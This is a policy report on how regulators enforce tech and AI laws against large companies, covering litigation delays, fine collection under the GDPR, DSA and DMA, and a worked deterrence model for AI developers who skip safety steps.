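The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, because a complaint system that loses most test calls would produce little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, staff training and more use of the technology office. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare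 or to create a process for finding breaches without them. Those were arguably the most important changes, because non-compliance often shows up only in structured reviews, as *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) points out.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became the department's commissioner in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) also describes a new Research and Analytics Division and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The department is now better equipped to look for breaches itself, though it's too early to say how much of that effort will go into checking hiring tools.

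Frontier developers are easier to supervise in one respect, because there are perhaps ten important companies to watch instead of thousands of employers. If OpenAI failed to publish a safety framework, it would be hard to overlook. But null compliance can still arise with incident reports. If a developer files none for a year, it may have had no incidents, or it may have decided that the incidents it had didn't meet the definition.

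### Can regulators use AI to catch up?

Some regulators already use AI to decide what to investigate. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes a Securities and Exchange Commission tool that flags suspicious company filings. The Environmental Protection Agency and the University of Chicago also built a trial system to choose which facilities to inspect. It improved detection of hazardous-waste violations by 47%.

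That is an impressive gain, but the AI Office would struggle to reproduce it. Tools that predict misconduct usually learn from many past inspections or cases, but the Office has only just begun to enforce the Act against a handful of very different companies. It also needs such a tool less, because it already knows which companies to watch.

Language models could help more with reading, and they have improved a lot since 2024. A model could compare a developer's safety framework with its transparency reports, list every promise that lacks a matching result and draft the next request for information. Much of the review that the city got wrong under Local Law 144 was a simpler version of this job, checking published documents against a list of requirements. Gerchick and colleagues wrote software to extract the results from bias audits, but they still had to enter some by hand because employers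 used so many formats. A regulator that can require a standard format would avoid much of this manual work.

AI can also do some of the work of testing models, such as writing test questions, running them and sorting the answers. A safety unit of 38 people could then spend more of its time on results that look wrong. It would still need computing power, access to the model and enough expertise to know when the automated tests had missed something.

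An automated check can miss a problem that nobody designed it to find. Karanicolas gives the example of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The company's own audits measured accuracy, which was about the same for Black and white defendants. They missed that its errors tended to rate Black defendants as too risky and white defendants as not risky enough. A regulator's AI could likewise approve a safety report that addresses every required topic but is wrong about the most important one.

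Companies can use AI too, and the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell to regulators or anyone else. A developer could use its best models to write longer and more careful replies, or to find weak points in a regulator's case. An agency that relies on a commercial model may also depend on a company it supervises, and would have to be careful about giving that model another developer's trade secrets. AI will probably help agencies most with documents they already hold. To get other documents, they will still need legal powers and company employees who are willing to talk.

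## What happens when a rich company fights in court?

Courts have hardly begun to apply the new AI laws, so the best evidence comes from competition law, where authorities have fought Intel, Google and Meta for many years. Competition cases are probably slower than most AI cases will be. To prove an illegal monopoly, an authority has to define a market, measure the company's power in it and show harm, and economists can argue about each of these for weeks. Whether a developer sent an incident report within 15 days is a much simpler question, but a dispute over whether a company followed its own vaguely worded safety framework would be more like a competition case.

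### How money helps

A rich company can pay for the many people a big case needs. The Justice Department (2026) told the appeals court that the trial over Google's search business lasted ten weeks and involved 4,598 exhibits, 48 live witnesses and testimony from another 40. Three law firms signed Google's 100-page opening brief for the appeal, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

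Agencies rarely publish what a single case costs them, but their budgets give a sense of scale. In 2021 Google paid phone makers, browser companies and carriers $26.3 billion under the contracts at issue in the search case, more than 100 times the Antitrust Division's entire budget for 2024. In *'It's Ridiculous.' Underfunded FTC and DOJ Can't Keep Fighting the Tech Giants* (Kantrowitz, 2020), former FTC trial lawyer Michael Kades called the two federal competition agencies "severely resource-constrained." Within three months, they had brought very large cases against both Google and Facebook (now Meta) despite the shortage.

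A rich company can also pay for evidence. When the FTC sued Meta, the judge relied on field experiments, app usage data and studies of what people did when an app went down, according to Kellogg Hansen (2025), the law firm that represented Meta. An AI developer could similarly commission dozens of new evaluations of its own models to show that a skipped test would have found nothing, and an agency would need engineers to answer them.

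A company can also fight over documents. In a case about young users of social media, Meta asked Washington, D.C.'s highest court to cancel orders to disclose communications about its internal research. The court refused in July 2026, as Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports, but the other side had to return to court to defend orders it had already won. Some evidence never reaches court. The Justice Department says that Google systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, continued for several years after it had a legal duty to keep them, and trained staff not to create "bad" evidence. Such conduct doesn't take much money, and Google still lost the case.

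Other disputes concern who should decide the case. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. In 2024 Google avoided a jury trial in the case over its advertising technology by giving the government a cheque for about $2.3 million, which covered all the damages the government was claiming. Because there were no damages left to decide, a judge heard the case alone.

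A rich company can also appeal. Intel lost its first appeal against a European fine in 2014, but kept going and eventually had most of the decision overturned. A company can profit even from an appeal it loses, if it can keep doing what the authority objects to in the meantime. If a disputed practice earns $2 billion a year and the appeal costs $50 million, one year's delay earns 40 times the cost of the appeal. Google asked for the search ruling to be put on hold when it appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). It has also tried to pause a trial brought by publishers over its advertising business, which the publishers call a "multi-year delay" in Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

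Companies do not always want delay, though. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google joined the Justice Department in asking the appeals court to hear the search case quickly, as early as 9 December 2026. A company already subject to an order it dislikes may want a quick ruling as much as the government does.

### How long the cases have taken

The years below run from the formal opening of proceedings, or the filing of the lawsuit, to the end of the main case, or to December 2026 if it is still going. This makes the Commission look faster than it was, since AMD had complained about its rival Intel in 2000, seven years before proceedings formally opened.

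| Case | Start | Main rulings | Outcome | Appeal | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (EU) | July 2007 | Commission decision May 2009; court rulings June 2014, September 2017, January 2022 and October 2024 | Intel overturned a €1.06 billion fine. The Commission imposed a smaller one in 2023, which a court cut to about €237 million in December 2025 | Main case over | 17 |
| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2010 | Commission decision June 2017; court rulings November 2021 and September 2024 | Commission won; fine of €2.42 billion | Over | 14 |
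| Google search (US) | October 2020 | Liability August 2024; remedies September 2025; final judgment December 2025 | Government won, but Google kept its Chrome browser | Both sides have appealed | 6 so far |
| Google advertising technology (US) | January 2023 | Liability April 2025; remedies September 2026 | Government won on most counts, but Google avoided a break-up | Google is appealing | 4 so far |
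| FTC v. Meta (US) | December 2020 | November 2025 | FTC lost | FTC has appealed | 6 so far |

None of the three American cases is close to over. In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive its case against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). In the advertising case, Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department has left open the possibility of its own appeal. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* estimated that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months, which would put a decision between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

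The advertising case still reached a liability ruling in a little over two years, compared with almost four for the search case, even though Google was the defendant in both. Much of the difference was probably due to the court. The Justice Department had sued in eastern Virginia, where judges are known for moving cases quickly, and Google tried and failed to have the case moved to New York. An agency can therefore save a lot of time, at no cost, by choosing the right court.

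### Why the government beat Google and lost to Meta

Two stretched federal agencies filed the search case and the Meta case within two months of each other. Both companies could afford any lawyer they wanted, but the cases had opposite results.

In the search case, the government had a stable market and a helpful precedent. Google handled 80% of American search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020, so nobody could seriously say it had lost its lead, however long the case lasted. Its contracts made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and about half of all queries went through those defaults. The judge found that these contracts deprived rivals of the user data they needed to improve. An appeals court had ruled against similar contracts in 2001, in the government's case against Microsoft, so the Justice Department did not need a new legal theory.

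The FTC had neither advantage. It argued that Facebook had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but by the time of the trial people mostly used Meta's apps to watch short videos from strangers, which they could also do on TikTok and YouTube. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), looking at content from friends took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Once TikTok and YouTube were counted as competitors, Meta's market share was too small for a monopoly.

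This hurt the FTC's case because the judge held that it had to prove a monopoly now, not just in the past. The FTC was seeking an injunction under a law that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. It argued that an old violation could still be doing harm. The judge thought a system that addressed such harm might be sensible, but Congress had not enacted one.

Delay hurt the FTC. In the last two years alone, the share of Facebook time that people spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter. But it's hard to blame most of the delay on Meta's money. The FTC had let both purchases through and waited eight years after the Instagram deal to sue. The judge then threw out its first complaint because it barely supported its monopoly claim, and the FTC didn't get a better one accepted until January 2022. TikTok had arrived in the United States in 2018,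 so the market was already changing before the FTC sued.

This problem would matter less in an AI case if the state sought a penalty. A failure to report an incident, for example, remains a breach of SB 53 even if the developer has since retired the model. An attorney general who wants a court to order better testing in future may have a harder time, because the company can say it has already changed its procedures.

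### What money does not decide

The standard of proof is the same for a rich company as for a poor one. In an American civil case, the government must usually show that its version is more likely than not, and extra lawyers can only change how the evidence looks against that standard. A company is also unlikely to overturn the facts on appeal, because appeals courts reject a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong. The Justice Department points out that Google has left many of the findings in the search case unchallenged.

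How much weight judges give to an agency's view depends more on the legal system than on the company. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges no longer have to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. European judges also decide the law for themselves, but they have traditionally given the Commission some leeway on complex economic and technical judgments. That should help the AI Office if it has to defend a finding that a company's risk assessment was inadequate.

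The courts will not excuse poor work by a regulator, as the Intel case shows. The Commission had fined Intel for giving computer makers rebates if they bought nearly all their chips from it. The judges eventually overturned this part of the decision because the Commission's analysis of whether the rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival was incomplete and contained errors. The AI Office would face the same risk if it took a weak technical analysis to court, which is another reason its shortage of engineers matters.

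Judges are also wary of drastic remedies. American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a big technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) explains that the judge in the advertising case thought a break-up would be too complex and that rules on sharing data and working with rivals would achieve the same result. The judge also set the rules to last six years, as Google wanted, instead of the 15 the government had proposed. Judges would probably be similarly reluctant to order a company to withdraw a popular AI model, whatever it spent on lawyers.

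### Do richer parties usually win?

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that parties who go to court repeatedly have an advantage over those who go once, because they can build expertise, choose which cases to settle and aim for favourable precedents. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues tested the idea in 1987 on about 5,900 decisions by American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties had an advantage of only about five percentage points, and governments did best.

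This is mildly encouraging for regulators, who go to court as often as anyone. But the decisions are old, and few of the cases probably resembled one between a small agency and a trillion-dollar company.

Famous cases are an even worse guide, because most disputes never reach a judgment and the ones that do are not typical. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in 1984. If both sides can see who would win, they save money by settling, so trials tend to be about cases that could go either way. Even if a company's wealth gave it a huge advantage, both sides would take that into account, and the result would be cheap settlements rather than courtroom wins. Agencies also drop cases they can't afford, or never open them, and nobody can count those properly. Two wins and a loss against Google and Meta therefore prove that an outspent agency can win, but they are very little evidence of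 how often money defeats enforcement.

### Court time and model time

The government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. By the time the judges chose remedies, generative AI had become an argument for leaving Google's businesses intact. According to Montoya, the judge in the advertising case gave weight to the possibility that AI would disrupt the market. The Justice Department draws the opposite conclusion in the search appeal, warning that AI products may lose their chance to challenge Google if it can keep using its profits to shut them out.

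AI products change faster than search engines do. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, a case as long as the search case has been so far would outlast 18 models. Even the quicker advertising case took long enough to reach a finding of liability that the developer would have gone through almost seven. By the time a judge rules that a company should have tested whether a model could help build biological weapons, the company might have long since stopped selling it.

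The comparison is a bit unfair, because the duty to test continues after any one model is replaced. A ruling on what a safety framework requires would also bind the company for its next model, and its competitors would read it. But a slow ruling can't prevent harm from the model that caused the dispute.

### Quicker ways to act

An authority can sometimes enforce a decision before the last appeal ends. In the EU, a company that appeals a Commission decision must normally obey it in the meantime. The Commission gave Google 90 days to change how it displayed shopping results, and Google changed them in September 2017, seven years before it lost its last appeal. Most of the damaging delay in that case came earlier, during the Commission's own investigation. The AI Office should also benefit from the rule that companies must comply while they appeal.

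Authorities can also issue interim orders, which apply while an investigation continues. The Commission opened a case against the chipmaker Broadcom in June 2019 and ordered it to suspend certain contract terms that October. A year later it accepted binding commitments and closed the case, only 16 months after opening it. In December 2025, within five months of opening an investigation into Meta, Italy's competition authority ordered the company to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

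Interim orders are still rare. The Broadcom order was the Commission's first in 18 years, partly because the Commission had to show both a likely breach and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models also don't expressly allow interim orders. A request to restrict or withdraw a model might serve the same purpose, but the AI Office would have to build a case for it first.

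Delay can even hurt the company if it needs permission before it can act. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from buying Arm, a chip designer. European and British regulators were also investigating, and the companies could not complete the deal while they waited. They gave up about two months after the FTC sued. AI developers mostly don't face this problem, because none of the three AI laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

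Settlements and commitments are quick only if the two sides agree on something useful. The Commission spent much of 2013 and 2014 negotiating commitments with Google over shopping results, then rejected the third offer and resumed preparing a formal decision. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, complains that some European cases against the technology giants ended in "a painfully negotiated settlement and marginal commitments". Companies can also argue about a settlement for years afterwards, as Meta is doing with its privacy settlement. In the search case, Google and the government were still fighting in October 2026 over how to carry out the court's remedies, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

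The AI Office can make a developer's commitments binding without proving a breach, so it may well get its first results this way. How much a developer offers will depend on what it expects to happen if it refuses, and a company that thinks the Office could not win in court has little reason to offer much.

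## Are fines against technology companies paid, and do they change conduct?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026 but had collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The commission handles many of the world's largest privacy cases because it enforces the GDPR against Meta, Google, TikTok and other companies with European headquarters in Ireland. It had already collected €19.9 million by October 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024). Between then and September 2026, it imposed more than €1 billion in new fines and collected almost no additional money.

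That collection rate is very low, but it doesn't show whether the companies behave better, because a company may change a product long before it pays a fine, and one that pays at once may change very little.

### Why Ireland has collected so little

An Irish data-protection fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal within 28 days, the regulator asks a court to confirm the fine. If the company appeals, the regulator can't collect anything until the court has heard the case.

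Most of the data protection fines are under appeal, according to TheStory.ie's *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected*. Many of them depended on a case that Meta's WhatsApp took to the EU's Court of Justice. WhatsApp wanted to challenge the European board of data protection authorities, which had told Ireland to raise WhatsApp's fine.

Ireland's data protection regulator fined companies more than €530 million in 2025 and had collected €125,000 of that when it released the figures. About €17 million of the €20 million it has collected in total comes from fines it imposed in 2022. It fined Meta €17 million that year over a series of data breaches, so that one fine probably accounts for most of the money collected.

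The regulator considers none of the fines uncollectable. That is plausible, because Meta and Google have large operations in Ireland and could hardly ignore an Irish court. But the courts may reduce or cancel some of the fines, and the companies keep the money until the courts rule.

Other countries collect fines faster than Ireland does. In France, for example, an appeal does not normally suspend a data-protection fine. But the law firm CMS counts about €6.11 billion in known GDPR fines across Europe, and Ireland imposed roughly two-thirds of that, so Irish court procedure delays payment of most of the money.

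Few complaints lead to a fine. The privacy group noyb calculated from the authorities' statistics that about 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. noyb files many complaints itself and wants tougher enforcement, and its figure includes minor disputes that an apology could settle. A single inquiry can also matter more than thousands of complaints. Ireland concluded 11,734 individual cases in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*, but its €531 million in fines came from four large inquiries.

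Inquiries by Ireland's data protection regulator can be very slow. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million for misusing people's location data, after an investigation that began in 2020 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026). The complaints went back to 2018. Google had already made several changes to how it handled users' data (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026).

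### Fines from Brussels

The European Commission, which will impose the AI Office's fines, secures payment much sooner. A company that appeals must either pay in the meantime or provide a financial guarantee.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). One reason was X's blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified an account, although anyone could buy the checkmark (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission also faulted X's public archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted data.

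X went to court but paid the fine, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026), which cites a Commission spokesman. Eleven days later, Alaphilippe complained in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the Commission would not say whether X had paid or given a guarantee. Either way, the Commission had secured the money by March. X's court challenge was still pending in September and had gained the US government's support, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

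The Commission has also imposed fines under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which governs how the largest platforms treat their users, rivals and business customers. The main fines under the two laws are:

| Company | Law | Opened | Decided | Fine | What the company changed or must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million | Let app developers advertise cheaper offers elsewhere, but introduced new fees |
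| Meta | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million | Agreed to offer a choice of less personalised ads from January 2026 |
| X | DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million | Must improve its ad archive and researchers' access by January 2027 |
| Temu | DSA | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million | Had to submit a plan for better risk assessment by August 2026 |
| AliExpress | DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million | Made commitments in 2025; had to submit a further plan by October 2026 |
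| Google | DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €890 million | Had changed some practices; had 60 days to comply fully |

These cases took between 13 and 28 months, much less time than the Irish inquiry into Google or the big competition cases took. Both laws set out companies' duties in advance, as the AI Act does, so two years is a reasonable guess for how long the AI Office's first contested fine will take.

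A company may take a long time to change its conduct after a decision against it. X offered to change the checkmark in March 2026, according to AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan for the ad archive and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had thought the plan insufficient, largely because its audit measures were weak. Users and researchers may therefore wait more than a year after the fine to benefit fully from the changes.

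The European Commission fined Google €890 million over its search engine and app store (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Google replied that its earlier changes to search had already reduced travel bookings, and that the Commission's demands for the app store could expose users to more risk (Rao, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, 2026). Google has an interest in saying so, but a change in conduct can harm users as well as benefit them.

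### What the Temu fine means for AI developers

The Temu decision is probably the closest precedent for AI safety. Unsafe products on the shopping site prompted the case, but the European Commission fined Temu for assessing the risk poorly. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen's criticism that the assessment "lacks specificity" and "is not grounded in solid evidence". The Commission treats such a failure as particularly serious (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*).

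The Temu case is encouraging for the AI Office because it shows the Commission is prepared to fine a company for an inadequate document. But the Commission was able to compare Temu's assessment with test purchases, which included unsafe baby toys. The AI Office would have to test the AI model itself to get comparable evidence.

The DSA also covers some AI products directly. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI therefore has to assess ChatGPT's risks under the DSA too, and can be fined up to 6% of its turnover for breaking the law.

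On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four compulsory annual risk reports, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and has still not made a final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, Meta will have reported the risk for years without adequately reducing it. An AI developer could similarly describe risks in a safety framework without adequately reducing them.

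### The FTC's $5 billion order against Facebook

Facebook was already under an FTC order when the agency imposed its best-known privacy penalty on the company. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users their information was private and then shared it. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, included no fine. It banned Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required the company to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. It also required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have outsiders assess it every two years for 20 years.

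In March 2018, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never installed the app that collected the data, but had a friend who did. The FTC investigated and alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over such sharing. It also alleged that Facebook had targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people provided for security.

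Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty in the world at the time. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, and Facebook paid that month. The new order lasts 20 years and also applies to Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook had to:

- create an independent privacy committee on its board
- review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch
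- have Mark Zuckerberg and its compliance officers certify compliance, with possible criminal penalties for a false certificate
- give an outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve, enough access to check the programme every two years
- report breaches that affect 500 or more users within 30 days

The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, objected that it did too little to restrict Facebook's data collection and that it protected executives from claims over past conduct.

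The order changed how Meta worked. Meta said in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It would have spent some of that anyway, for example to comply with the GDPR, but the order's compliance terms may well have cost it more than the penalty.

Facebook also paid its fine and continued some of the conduct that had led to it. In 2018, it had promised to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user had not used the app for 90 days. In July 2020, three months after paying, it disclosed that about 5,000 developers had continued to receive data after that limit. Facebook said it had fixed the problem after discovering it, so this may have been carelessness rather than defiance.

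The FTC alleged in May 2023 that Meta had broken both orders. Besides the sharing with apps, it accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and it cited weaknesses the assessor had found in the privacy programme. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18 and to halt new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta called this a political stunt. In November 2026 it was still disputing the FTC's power to change the settlement, so the order has helped the FTC monitor Meta's conduct but has not let it correct that conduct quickly.

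### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition search engine, which it sells mainly to police forces. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. By late 2025 Clearview had apparently paid none of these fines, which total almost €96 million.

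Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It has no known assets there either, so European authorities have nothing to seize. They could ask an American court to enforce their fines, but American courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign governments' penalties.

Regulators had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the product, and the police couldn't avoid paying because they were within its jurisdiction. Such cases probably helped keep Clearview out of the European market, although they didn't remove Europeans' faces from its database.

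OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have European offices and many European customers, so they can't ignore European fines as Clearview has without giving up a lot of revenue. A foreign laboratory that publishes its model's weights for free might be able to ignore them. The AI Office could still act against European companies that built products on the model, but it might never collect a fine from the laboratory.

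### When enforcement changed a product

The Commission got one of its quickest results without imposing a fine, so the case does not show up in totals of fines collected. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing whether they might be addictive, especially for children. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok paused them within days, and in August the company made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024).

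TikTok also avoided a fine over its advertising archive by offering commitments, which the Commission accepted on the same day that it fined X, partly for a similar problem. SHMA's *EU Digital Services Act* quotes the Commission as saying "our aim is compliance". TikTok has been much less cooperative in a case that threatens the core of its business. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations, and the company promised to fight it, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

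France got Google to change a product by demanding a specific fix. In January 2022 its data-protection authority announced a €150 million fine because refusing cookies, the small files that websites use to track people, took more clicks than accepting them. It ordered Google to make refusing as easy as accepting and threatened to charge another €100,000 for each day of delay. Within about three months, Google had begun to introduce a "reject all" button across Europe. But in 2025 the authority fined Google €325 million, partly for steering people towards advertising cookies on a different screen, where they created an account.

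Companies seem to change most readily when an authority can name a particular feature and set a deadline. An order to publish a missing safety framework by Friday is similarly specific. An order to assess catastrophic risk properly is much harder to enforce, because a company can keep submitting slightly better documents.

### Companies that comply before any case

Defenders of these laws argue, with good evidence, that fines understate the laws' effect because many companies comply without waiting for an investigation. Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU in March 2024, before the Commission had opened any DMA case against it. Several large social networks began to offer European users feeds without personalised recommendations when their DSA duties started in 2023.

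Companies can also comply by keeping a feature out of Europe, as Apple has done with some iPhone functions. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) lists "delayed features and unclear benefits" alongside fines in its headline on the law's record. A regulator might want a risky AI model delayed, but delaying a harmless feature is mostly a loss.

The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured early compliance with the GDPR on more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, before any authority had issued a major fine under it, the websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, by 15% for EU users. This supports the defenders, because the reduction would not appear in a list of fines.

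But the overall reduction had disappeared by the end of that year. A reduction lasted only among advertising suppliers, the category that regulators examined most closely. AI developers' early compliance could also fade if the AI Office and the attorneys general never check it.

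## Are the penalties large enough to deter?

A company that treats the law purely as a cost will break a rule when it gains more from doing so than it expects to pay in penalties. The economist Gary Becker (1974) formalized this idea in *Crime and Punishment*. In his model, offenders keep the whole gain if they escape punishment and the gain minus the punishment if they don't, and they weigh each outcome by its probability.

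The model is simplest for a company that doesn't mind risk, and so treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million. Such a company complies if the expected penalty, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain. Delay also matters, because the company can invest the money until it has to pay. With delay included, a fine deters if:

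pF/(1 + r)^t > G

- p is the chance that the company ends up paying
- F is the fine
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could earn on the money in the meantime
- t is the number of years between the breach and the payment
- G is the company's gain from the breach

Companies rarely calculate like this, and many comply out of habit or because their staff believe in the rule. The model is most useful for companies that would break the rule if it were profitable.

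### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue gains $200 million by skipping a required safety step. These figures are invented, but $200 million is less than three days' revenue, so the developer could plausibly gain that much by releasing a model a few weeks early.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $900 million. If the developer pays after six years and its discount rate is 10%, the fine is worth about $508 million today. It therefore deters only if the chance of having to pay it exceeds about 39%.

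That figure is hard to reach, because p is the chance that all of the first four steps of enforcement, from discovery to collection, succeed. If each succeeded four times in five, p would be 41%, and the largest fine the law allows would only just deter. The Commission also rarely fines companies the maximum. A fine of $300 million, a third of the ceiling, would be worth $169 million when discounted over six years, so it could not deter this breach even if the developer were certain to pay.

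Even if the developer were certain to pay immediately, a single $1 million penalty under California's SB 53 could not deter the breach, and the state would need to penalize 200 separate violations to match the gain. New York, which has higher maximum penalties, would need to penalize 68 violations.

California's general consumer law allows only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 80,000 violations to match a gain of $200 million. A product with millions of users could reach that number. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the courts counted misleading marketing materials individually. But if a company quietly skips a safety test, the state may have no misleading statements to count.

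### How an EU appeal changes the answer

The assumption of a six-year delay is too pessimistic for the EU, because a company that appeals a fine must pay it provisionally or provide a guarantee. The guarantee has to cover interest as well as the fine, according to EU Monitor's *Amendment of Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2018/1046* (2022). In a 2017 case reproduced by lagen.nu, the companies had three months to pay, after which interest would accrue at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 3.5 percentage points.

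Suppose the six years consist of a two-year investigation and a four-year appeal. If the developer pays provisionally, it loses the use of the money after two years, and the chance of paying needed to deter it falls from 39% to 27%. If it instead gives a guarantee and owes 4% interest during the appeal (another invented figure), the chance needed is 34%, because the interest offsets only part of what the developer can earn by keeping the money.

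| Fine and timing | Value today | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million, paid at once | $900 million | 22% |
| $900 million, paid provisionally after two years | $744 million | 27% |
| $900 million, guaranteed during the appeal at 4% interest | $594 million | 34% |
| $900 million, paid after six years without interest | $508 million | 39% |
| $300 million, paid provisionally after two years | $248 million | 81% |
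| $300 million, paid after six years without interest | $169 million | Cannot deter |

A company that pays provisionally and then wins gets its money back, and may also get interest, as Deutsche Telekom did when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in its favour in June 2024. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission must pay interest on part of fine unduly imposed*, the Commission owed this interest even if it had earned nothing by investing the money. Provisional payment therefore removes most of the reward for delay while doing little harm to a company with a good case.

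A company can still escape a fine by keeping a breach secret for long enough. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and a court case pauses it. The AI Office can therefore keep a slow investigation within the time limit fairly easily, but only if it suspects something within five years of the breach ending.

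### Do penalties deter companies in practice?

The broadest evidence offers only weak support for deterrence. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate offending. It calculated 25 average effects for different combinations of policy and study design. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

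Punishment alone had no consistent effect. Across ten sets of results that compared companies at one point in time, the average correlation between punishment and compliance was 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. Combinations of different measures did slightly better, with a statistically significant correlation of 0.11 at company level, but that would account for only about 1% of the variation in companies' behaviour.

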